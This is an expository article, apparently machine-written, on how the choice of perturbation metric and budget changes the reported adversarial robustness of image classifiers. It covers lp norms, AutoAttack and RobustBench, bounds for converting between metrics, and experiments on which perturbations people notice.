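# How the choice of perturbation metric changes reported adversarial robustness

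## What a robust accuracy score measures

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "frog" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes a person can hardly see could make an otherwise accurate classifier output the wrong label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and a classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps the right label while someone tries to make it fail. Researchers usually summarize this property as a single percentage, the robust accuracy. Anyone who computes it must first decide which changes the attacker may make, and that requires a rule for measuring the size of a change. The same classifier can get a very different percentage under a different rule.

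### One image, one classifier, one permitted change

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each number in a photograph of a frog by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The classifier passes on that image only if it outputs "frog" for every combination of changes the attacker could make.

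The change made to an input is the perturbation, written δ. The perturbation metric is the rule that measures its size, though some of these rules are not metrics in the mathematical sense. The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. The metric and budget together make up the threat model. Security researchers use the term more broadly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), for example, also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge. Benchmarks usually hold these fixed, with an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and succeeds by causing any wrong label.

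Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier passes. For n images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ and a classifier f:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with d(xᵢ, δ) ≤ ε

Here d(x, δ) is the size of the change δ when applied to image x. The most common metrics depend only on δ, but a metric can also depend on x, since a speckle that stands out on a blank wall may be invisible on gravel. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

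Robust accuracy can also be calculated from the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image. It is the share of images for which that size exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it this way because varying ε then gives a whole robustness curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also reports curves. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead averaged the smallest sizes, which requires no choice of ε but doesn't show how the sizes vary from image to image.

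In practice, nobody can check every permitted perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard under ℓp budgets, even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run attacks, algorithms that search the permitted set for a perturbation that causes an error. If the attack finds none, the image counts as robust even though a damaging perturbation may exist, so the reported score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value.

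The attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if the success rate counts every image that ends up misclassified, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images in the documentation of their software. The classifier labels 46 of them correctly before any attack. Two attacks run in sequence find errors on 20 of those, which leaves 26 of the 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. The attack success rate is 20 out of 46, or 43%. If the four images that were wrong from the start are also counted, it is 24 out of 50, or 48%. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the classifier must get the original image right, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states its denominator.

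### Four sizes for one change

The usual metrics are the ℓp norms. Suppose an image has only four values, and two perturbations change them by A = (8, 0, −4, 1) and B = (4, 4, 4, 4), in units of 1/255.

| Norm | What it computes | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 3 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 13 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 9 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 8 | 4 |

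Perturbation B is larger than A in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows B but not A, while an ℓ1 budget of 13/255 allows A but not B. If only A fools the classifier, then judged on these two perturbations alone, the classifier passes under the ℓ∞ budget and fails under the ℓ1 budget.

### How the usual budgets came about

The best-known early argument for ℓ∞ is based on the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per value and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not treat two inputs differently if every value differs by less than that precision. An ℓ∞ budget expresses this condition directly because it limits the change to each value separately.

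They also showed how much an attacker can change a classifier's output within such a limit. Suppose a classifier adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size is still ε however large n is, so with thousands of input values, tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

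The precision argument supports a budget of about 1/255, or one storage step. It does not support the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is eight steps. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to alter a photograph of a panda, matching the smallest bit of the image as their network received it. In the same paper, they used a much larger budget, ε = 0.25, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. They justified this one differently, on the grounds that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

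Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most attacks treat them as continuous. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found perturbations so small that rounding could undo them, so its success rates count only images that still fool the classifier after rounding.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, helped make ℓ∞ the default by building a training method around it. Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that make the worst permitted loss small on average:

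minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Madry and colleagues (2018) trained models to minimise the worst-case loss over a set S of permitted perturbations. They wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, but they used the ℓ∞ ball because earlier work had, and left richer notions of similarity to later research. Most of the field kept using the ball. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed the literature on defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and inferred one common set of rules for well over fifty papers: the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add any perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε.

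Convenience played a part in the choice of ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in a direction that raises the classifier's loss and then moves it back to the nearest permitted image. A short formula gives that nearest image for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues list the reference budgets now in use. ImageNet is a collection of much larger photographs in a thousand classes.

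| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

The ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image across their full range. An attacker who changes all 3,072 equally can move each by 8/255 of its range under the ℓ∞ budget, by a little over 2/255 under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and by about 1/255 under the ℓ1 budget, so the three entries in a row are not equivalent. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) calls the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets standard but takes the ℓ1 budget from one earlier paper on ℓ1 attacks.

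Two tools now provide a common procedure for testing classifiers at these budgets. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the first, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and try to increase different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier without needing access to its internals. The user sets no parameters. The second tool, RobustBench, is a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack and also accepts lower scores from attacks that outsiders design for a particular model. It excludes some kinds of classifiers that standard attacks handle badly, such as those with random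 components. It ranks models at only three of the six budgets in the table: both ℓ∞ entries, and ℓ2 on CIFAR-10.

### Budgets that do not treat every pixel alike

An ℓp norm weights every pixel equally, but human vision does not. Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a slight rotation of an image is almost imperceptible to a person but produces a large ℓp distance, while a change with a small norm can remove an edge that people rely on.

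The simplest fix is to keep the norm but weight the pixels. Each place in an image has a just noticeable difference, the smallest change an observer detects there, and the metric can divide each change by that threshold. Suppose the thresholds for the four values above are 16, 2, 4 and 2 steps. The changes in A are then 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5 thresholds, and those in B are 0.25, 2, 1 and 2. The largest change is now 1 threshold for A and 2 for B, which reverses their order under the plain ℓ∞ norm.

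Other metrics compare the two images as wholes. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. It increases with similarity, so one minus SSIM serves as the size of the perturbation. LPIPS compares the internal features a neural network computes for each image, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which distorted patch looks closer to an original. DISTS also uses network features, but it changes little when one patch of grass is replaced by a similar one. DreamSim is fitted to people's choices among whole images and gives more weight to layout and content.

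Data-dependent metrics do not rely on human vision. Such a metric might scale the budget for each input feature by how much that feature varies in the training data, or permit changes only in directions that matter little for the task. These metrics are a natural option when the input is not an image.

### What a budget is for

The right choice among these rules depends on the purpose of the budget. Researchers have had three purposes in mind, often without saying which.

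One reason to limit a perturbation is to keep it unnoticed. Much of the early work has roughly this aim, but ℓp norms are poorly suited to it. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a huge one in any ℓp norm. Raising ε enough to allow the shift would also allow changes that anyone can see. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to be suspicious.

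Another reason to limit the perturbation is to preserve the true label. The picture of the frog may look odd, but it should still show a frog. Croce and colleagues give this as the basis of the RobustBench budgets, which are meant to be small enough that no permitted perturbation changes the true label. If that assumption is wrong for some images, the score counts correct answers as errors.

The last purpose of a robust accuracy score is to describe what a real attacker can do. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want to watch the stream and only the automated copyright filter has to be fooled. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss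 a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original picture to measure a perturbation against.

Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as precise enough to allow cumulative work. They also argue that a classifier that fails under small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right when the attacker can edit the image file directly. It is less obvious when the attacker has to work through a camera or keep a piece of malware running, because the attacker may then be unable to use the perturbations that break the classifier.

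### How a score can come out too high

Robustness is overstated when the reported robust accuracy is higher than the classifier would achieve against the perturbations that matter for the claim. This can happen in three ways, each of which requires a different remedy.

The set of perturbations a threat model permits may leave out relevant ones. A classifier's robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 can be measured correctly even if the classifier mislabels the same photographs when they are shifted by a pixel. The score does not measure robustness to small changes in general, and a better attack within the same set would not reveal these errors.

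The attack may search the set badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. A version that used slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all cases but one, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. One cause is that when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient that PGD follows becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions, and the apparent robustness falls.

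The choice of metric also affects how strong the available attacks are. Under ℓ1, earlier attacks first moved the image back within the budget and then clipped its values to the range from 0 to 1. This wasted part of the budget on values no image can have. Croce and Hein showed that it also kept the attack from reaching part of the permitted set, so earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. For learned distances such as LPIPS, no short formula gives the nearest permitted image, and even ℓ0 has no AutoAttack baseline. A high score under an unfamiliar metric may therefore reflect either a robust classifier or just an underdeveloped attack.

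Finally, the developer may have fitted the model to the tested set. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss inside one chosen S, and RobustBench by design tests submissions under the threat model their developers trained for. Even an accurate score for that threat model can predict little about performance under other perturbations. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier, whose robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 is zero, labelled 74.4% of them correctly. Three classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a buyer could not have predicted the fog results from the three ℓ∞ scores.

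## What mathematics says about converting between metrics

Sometimes we can bound a classifier's score under one threat model from its score under another, without running a second test. Suppose a set S′ contains every perturbation in a smaller set S. To pass on an image under S′, a classifier must label it correctly under every perturbation in S′, including those in S. So for any classifier and test set, true robust accuracy under S′ cannot be higher than under S.

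True robust accuracy cannot rise when the set of permitted perturbations grows, but measured robust accuracy can, because an attack may search the larger set less thoroughly. Such a rise proves that the attack missed perturbations it should have found.

If neither perturbation set contains the other, no general rule determines which robustness score will be higher. Each set includes a perturbation that the other excludes, so a classifier may pass under either one and fail under the other. Comparing a classifier's two scores therefore requires measuring both.

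### How far the norms can disagree

For a perturbation δ of an input with d values, the common norms satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

The first inequality holds because the sum of the squared changes is at least as large as the largest square. The second holds because squaring the sum of the absolute changes gives the sum of the squares plus products that are never negative. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the absolute changes and a list of d ones. The last holds because d squares add up to at most d times the largest. The constants cannot be tightened, because each inequality is an equality for some perturbation. The first two are equalities when only one value changes, since the perturbation then has the same size in all three norms, and the last two are equalities when every value changes equally.

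So at the same ε, the ℓ∞ budget permits the most perturbations and the ℓ1 budget the fewest. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, conclude that robustness under ℓ∞ implies robustness under the other norms. They print one inequality backwards in their explanation, but the conclusion is right. The result is less useful in practice than it seems, because benchmarks use very different values of ε for different norms.

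On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 sits at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget. Its ℓ2 length is 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the reference ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, an attacker can move a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget, so neither ball contains the other. This still holds when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, since any value in that range can move by 0.5 in at least one direction.

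*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the general condition under which neither ball contains the other. For p < q, this happens when ε_p lies strictly between ε_q and d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q. All three pairs of reference CIFAR-10 budgets meet this condition. For example, the ℓ1 budget of 12 lies between 0.031 and 96, the limits given by the ℓ∞ budget. The ImageNet budgets also meet it at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels.

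For a classifier proved robust at one of the reference budgets, the table gives the largest budget in each norm at which that proof alone guarantees robustness.

| Proved for CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed under ℓ∞ | Guaranteed under ℓ2 | Guaranteed under ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 at 12 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

Every off-diagonal entry is smaller than the reference budget in its column, usually by a wide margin. For example, the ℓ∞ proof covers only a sixteenth of the ℓ2 reference budget.

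### Linear classifiers

Conversions can be more precise when the classifier's form is known. A two-class linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input values, with weights wᵢ, adds a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the total. The margin, m, is the distance of the total from zero. The attacker succeeds by shifting the total by m.

Under an ℓ1 budget, the best perturbation changes only the value with the largest absolute weight, by the full ε. Under ℓ2, it changes each value in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ∞, it moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which is the perturbation Goodfellow and colleagues used.

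| Norm | Largest shift within budget ε | ε at which the input breaks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε × largest \|wᵢ\| | m / largest \|wᵢ\| |
| ℓ2 | ε × √(Σwᵢ²) | m / √(Σwᵢ²) |
| ℓ∞ | ε × Σ\|wᵢ\| | m / Σ\|wᵢ\| |

Only m varies from image to image. Changing the norm therefore multiplies the breaking ε of every image by the same constant. Göpfert and colleagues state this as a theorem: for a linear classifier, a different norm stretches or compresses the robustness curve along the budget axis and changes nothing else. (The theorem leaves aside the limits on pixel values.)

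However, the amount of stretching depends on the weights. A classifier that uses only one input value fails at the same ε under all three norms. One that weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally fails at an ℓ1 budget 3,072 times its ℓ∞ budget. Two linear classifiers can therefore change rank when the norm changes, even though neither curve changes shape.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analyse a task, borrowed from Tsipras and colleagues, where this happens. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has d weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. For example, d could be 10,000 and η could be 0.03.

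One classifier reads only the strong value and is right 95% of the time. No ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 changes its answer, but an ℓ1 perturbation of just over 1 reverses it. Another classifier adds up the weak values. For a positive input, the sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker needs a budget of about 300 to overturn a typical answer, but an ℓ∞ attacker needs only 0.06 per value, which shifts each value's mean from 0.03 to −0.03.

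No classifier for this task can be robust to both ℓ∞ attacks of size 2η and ℓ1 attacks of size 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak values of a positive input so that they look negative, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong value of a negative input. Both altered inputs then have a strong value that usually points to the positive class and weak values that point to the negative one. They follow the same distribution, so whatever label the classifier gives, it is wrong for one of them.

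This task is far simpler than recognising photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such examples may not reflect what happens on real data. But the theorem does rule out a method that always turns robustness under one of these norms into robustness under both.

### Curved boundaries

The theorem about stretching does not hold when the boundary between the classes is curved. Göpfert and colleagues use a classifier that puts points below the parabola x₂ = x₁² in one class and points above it in the other. Two points below the parabola are enough to show the effect.

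| Point | ℓ1 distance to the curve | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

The shortest path from (0, −1) to the parabola is straight up, and a change to one coordinate has the same size in every norm. The shortest path from (1.21, −0.46) under ℓ2 is diagonal, so both coordinates change by 0.71.

Suppose half the test points lie at each position. Under ℓ2, robust accuracy drops from 100% to 0% in a single step at ε = 1. Under ℓ∞, it drops to 50% at ε = 0.71 and to 0% at ε = 1. Rescaling ε therefore cannot convert one accuracy curve into the other.

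How much the shapes differ also depends on where the data lie. Göpfert and colleagues obtained almost identical curves under all three norms for another set of points around the same parabola. We therefore can't predict how a classifier's score will convert between norms from the classifier alone.

### Combining two guarantees

Perhaps a developer who has proved robustness under both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can infer something about ℓ2, which lies between them. Croce and Hein calculated exactly how much. If no perturbation in either ball causes an error, the classifier is robust under ℓ2 up to

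√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

With the CIFAR-10 reference budgets this comes to 0.218. The ℓ1 guarantee alone already gives 0.217, so the ℓ∞ guarantee adds almost nothing.

For a linear classifier, the same two guarantees imply a much larger ℓ2 guarantee. Its boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on the correct side, so does every line segment between them. These segments form the convex hull of the two balls, which contains an ℓ2 ball of radius roughly √(ε₁ε∞). At the reference budgets this radius is 0.61, more than twice what is guaranteed for a classifier of unknown form. A linear classifier that is robust at the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ reference budgets is therefore also robust at the ℓ2 reference budget of 0.5.

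Many neural networks fall between these cases. A network built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, is linear within small regions of the input space. If the region around an image contains both balls, the stronger bound applies there. Croce and Hein trained networks to enlarge these regions and tested them at smaller CIFAR-10 budgets of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞. They could prove robustness under all three norms at once for 35.4% of 1,000 test images, but the network labelled only 53% of unaltered test images correctly.

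Networks trained for provable robustness under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ alone did much worse on the combined test, where at most 2% of the images were proved robust. These low figures partly reflect the limits of the proof method. For one network, no images were proved robust, but it misclassified only 52% of them, with or without an attack, and whether it is robust on the other 48% is unknown.

The argument about flat boundaries also applies to an attacker who mixes perturbations, for example by adding ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, each at half strength. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a linear classifier is as robust to such mixtures as it is to an attacker who picks the more effective of the two types for each input. But they also prove that, on a version of their task, combining ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts produces a stronger attack than either type alone, even against a linear classifier.

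### Budgets with unequal thresholds

Perceptual and data-dependent metrics often set a separate limit on the change to each input value. If an attacker can change value i by at most ε·tᵢ, where tᵢ is the threshold for that value, the attacker can shift the score of a linear classifier with weights wᵢ by at most ε·Σtᵢ|wᵢ|. An input with margin 1 therefore reaches the decision boundary at ε = 1/Σtᵢ|wᵢ|.

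Two linear classifiers, A and B, both have margin 1 on an input with two values. A has weights (1, 3) and B has weights (4, 1).

| Budget | A breaks at | B breaks at |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| ℓ2 | 0.316 | 0.243 |
| ℓ∞, which is t = (1, 1) | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| t = (0.5, 1.5) | 0.200 | 0.286 |

At ε = 0.22 with equal thresholds, A passes and B fails. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, A fails and B passes. The thresholds add up to 2 in both cases, so the attacker's total allowance is the same, but more of it now falls on the second value, which A relies on. Even a small shift can reverse the ranking, because the two classifiers tie at thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, and B leads once the thresholds move further apart.

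A is the more robust classifier under all three ordinary norms, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but this order does not hold under every other metric. Trained networks sometimes change rank between metrics as well.

The thresholds do limit how much can change. Let t_min and t_max be the smallest and largest.

- Robustness up to ε with equal thresholds guarantees robustness up to ε/t_max with the unequal ones, because at that budget no value moves by more than ε.
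- Robustness up to ε with the unequal thresholds guarantees robustness up to ε·t_min with equal ones.

Converting a guarantee to the other metric and back shrinks it by a factor of t_max/t_min, which is 3 in the example. These bounds apply to any classifier and to weighted versions of every ℓp norm.

A classifier is sure to keep its lead over another on an image after the thresholds change if its breaking ε there is more than t_max/t_min times the other's. Under equal thresholds, A's breaking ε was only 1.25 times B's, well below the ratio of 3 in this example.

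Perceptual thresholds can differ by much more than that within one picture. In the earlier four-value example, they ranged from 2 to 16 steps of 1/255, a ratio of 8. Proving that no change of up to 8 steps causes an error guarantees robustness only to changes of up to half of each value's threshold. Proving robustness to changes of up to each value's full threshold guarantees it only for a uniform budget of 2 steps.

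In extreme cases, a guarantee under one metric does not transfer to another at all. If a budget sets some feature's threshold to zero because the attacker cannot change it, robustness under that budget guarantees nothing under a uniform one, which lets that feature change. Conversely, a uniform guarantee does not cover a metric that counts only the part of a perturbation lying along chosen directions, because that metric permits unlimited change in the remaining directions.

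Data-dependent budgets can also account for correlations. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, write the general constraint as ‖Ωδ‖p ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. A diagonal matrix with entries 1/tᵢ gives the thresholds above. Another choice gives the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, and allows larger changes in directions where the data vary more. The square roots of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ then replace t_max and t_min.

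In the German credit records that Erdemir and colleagues used, loan amount and repayment period have a correlation of 0.62. If both features are scaled to unit variance, the attacker can make a change of length 1.27ε when the two rise together, but only 0.62ε when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The ratio between these lengths is about 2, and it would be 14 if the correlation were 0.99.

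Two such budgets can differ in how demanding they are at the same ε. Erdemir and colleagues trained a detector of spam accounts on Twitter and tried to prove its robustness on 1,000 spammers at ε = 0.3. With the same detector, they succeeded for 34.7% of the spammers under a uniform budget and 80.2% under a Mahalanobis budget. They count this as an advantage of non-uniform budgets. But they had scaled the features to unit variance, and for such features the volume of the Mahalanobis set at a given ε is never larger than that of the uniform set, and is smaller when the features are correlated. Some of the gain may therefore come from requiring robustness to fewer perturbations.

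### When the developer does not know the metric

All these conversions assume that the developer knows which metric will matter. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a classification task in which a small model can withstand attacks under any one metric known in advance, but only a very large model can withstand them if the attacker chooses the metric after training.

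In a simplified version of the task, each input consists of three copies of its label, each encrypted with a different key. The possible metrics are weighted Hamming distances, which add up the weights of the features that the attacker changes. Each metric weights two of the copies so heavily that changing either one uses up the attacker's whole budget, but the attacker can replace the third copy freely.

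The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. A developer who knows the metric stores the key to a protected copy, and the classifier reads the correct label from it. If the developer has to pick a key without knowing the metric, the attacker can query the finished classifier to find out which copy it reads, choose a metric that leaves that copy unprotected, and replace it with an encryption of the wrong label. A model with all three keys would withstand this attack, because at least two of the three decrypted labels are always correct.

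The full construction has n encrypted copies of the label, each with its own ℓ-bit key, and every metric protects more than half of the copies. The attacker changes one copy at a time to encrypt the opposite label and checks whether the classifier's accuracy changes. If it does, the model must store that copy's key. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a model with fewer than (n/2)·ℓ bits stores fewer than half of them, and the attacker can choose a metric that protects none of the copies the model reads.

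With n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10 billion, a model of about 10 billion bits is enough if the metric is known in advance. If the attacker chooses the metric afterwards, the theorem implies that the model needs at least 50 trillion bits, 5,000 times as many.

Several assumptions support this result. The encryption must remain secure against anyone who lacks even a small part of a key, a property that Döttling and colleagues derive from standard assumptions in cryptography. The learner, the classifier and the attacker must all run in a feasible amount of time. The attacker must be able to query the classifier before settling on a metric. And the size of the model must have a limit, since otherwise the developer could simply store every key. (The training examples contain small pieces of the keys, so a learner with enough examples can reconstruct them all.)

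Labels are not known to be hidden in this way in photographs, so the theorem does not imply that a robust image classifier needs thousands of times more memory. It shows that a developer may be able to defend against each metric separately but not against whichever one the attacker picks. The obstacle here is memory, whereas in Tramèr and Boneh's task it is the data, so a larger model would not help there.

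A developer who is unsure only about the size of the budget is better off, because balls of different sizes in one norm fit inside each other. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, prove that a learner can then find a robust classifier from ordinary labelled examples if two conditions hold. The family of candidate classifiers must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and some classifier in the family must make no errors under the true budget. The learner can look for the largest budget at which some candidate still classifies every training example correctly under perturbation.

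Without the second condition, labelled examples are not enough, even for nested balls. The classifier with the fewest errors under a small budget may not have the fewest under a large one, and the examples do not show which budget the attacker has.

If the norm is uncertain too, the candidate perturbation sets can be the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of all sizes, which form three nested families. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning is possible for any finite number of such families, given a perfect attack oracle. The oracle takes any classifier and input and either returns a permitted perturbation that changes the output or confirms that none exists.

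*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) had already dropped all assumptions about the set of permitted perturbations by relying on interaction with an attacker or oracle. But its guarantees require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is stricter than requiring a finite VC dimension. Even the family of rules that compare one number with a threshold does not meet this condition.

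Another remedy is to let the classifier abstain. Lechner and colleagues count an abstention as an error on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. If some candidate classifier makes no errors under the true perturbation set, a learner that may abstain can succeed without an oracle when the possible perturbation sets form a finite number of nested families.

The oracle is harder to obtain than the other remedy. AutoAttack can miss a perturbation that exists, and it searches only the set its user specifies, whereas the oracle in these theorems searches the attacker's true set without revealing the set in advance.

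## Experiments on which perturbations people notice

Researchers often justify a small ℓp budget by saying that people will not notice the changes it permits, a claim that has to be tested with experiments on people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with an ℓp norm. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

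### Finding the just noticeable change

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different from the original. They could step back to the original at any time.

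Each photograph came with ten perturbation patterns. Two came from PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), both standard attacks, applied to the image classifier Inception V3. FGSM takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The other eight patterns changed a chosen set of values by the same amount, raising dark values and lowering bright ones so that all stayed in the valid range. The sets ranged from one red value to all 268,203 values in the image. Some patterns scattered the changes over the picture, some packed them into a rectangle, and one placed them on the animal's eyes. With these eight patterns, participants could give up if they saw nothing after 128 steps.

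In four extra trials that checked attention, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of this all four times. The results therefore describe careful observers, who probably notice more than someone scrolling past a picture.

### Ruling out every p at once

On a given photograph, the ℓ2 size at which people noticed a change depended on the pattern. On the macaw, the median ℓ2 size was about 1,049 for the PGD pattern and 4,402 for the pattern that changed every value, in units of 1/255. The gap was wider for the ℓ1 norm on the panda, where the medians were 8,928 for scattered dots and 1,068,581 for FGSM. On the cat, a small rectangle became noticeable at an ℓ∞ size of 35 and a larger one at 12. The ℓ0 norm fails because it ignores how strong a change is, and participants noticed most patterns only once the changes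 were strong enough.

To rule out all other values of p, such as 2.5, Sen and colleagues compared two patterns that each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph. One scattered the changes at random, and the other put them around the cat's eyes.

When a pattern changes s values by the same amount a, its p-norm is a·s^(1/p). Both patterns change 288 values, so for any p they have the same norm exactly when they have the same a. If any p-norm determined what people notice, both patterns would become noticeable at the same a. The median participant needed a = 62 to notice the scattered dots but 37 to notice the eyes. If the two sets of thresholds came from the same distribution, a gap this large would arise about once in 100,000 experiments.

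A comparison on the panda image gave a similar result. People took a median of 57.5 steps to notice a change in the red value of 288 scattered pixels, and 31 to notice a change in all three colour values of 96 scattered pixels, which also alters 288 values.

A weighted norm could account for both results by giving more weight to the eyes and less to red, but it can't account for another result from the panda image. A perturbation confined to a central rectangle of 30,603 values became noticeable at a median of 6 steps, while one that changed all 268,203 values became noticeable at a median of 9.5. At any step, the full perturbation made the same changes inside the rectangle and many more outside it. The extra changes made the perturbation harder to notice, but they can't reduce a p-norm, even one that weights each value separately.

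Sen and colleagues suspect that the rectangle's border stood out against the panda's black-and-white fur. The full pattern has no border and only lowers the contrast of the whole picture. They report this reversal for one photograph, so it may be uncommon, but it is a problem for any budget that only sets a separate threshold for each pixel.

### Why the 3-norm came closest

The researchers also tested three measures that aren't norms of the pixel changes. These were SSIM, the earth mover's distance (the least effort needed to turn one image's histogram of values into the other's), and the distance between the two images' 2,048 features in Inception V3's last hidden layer. Each gave very different sizes for changes that people found equally noticeable. On the macaw, for example, the median feature distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD pattern.

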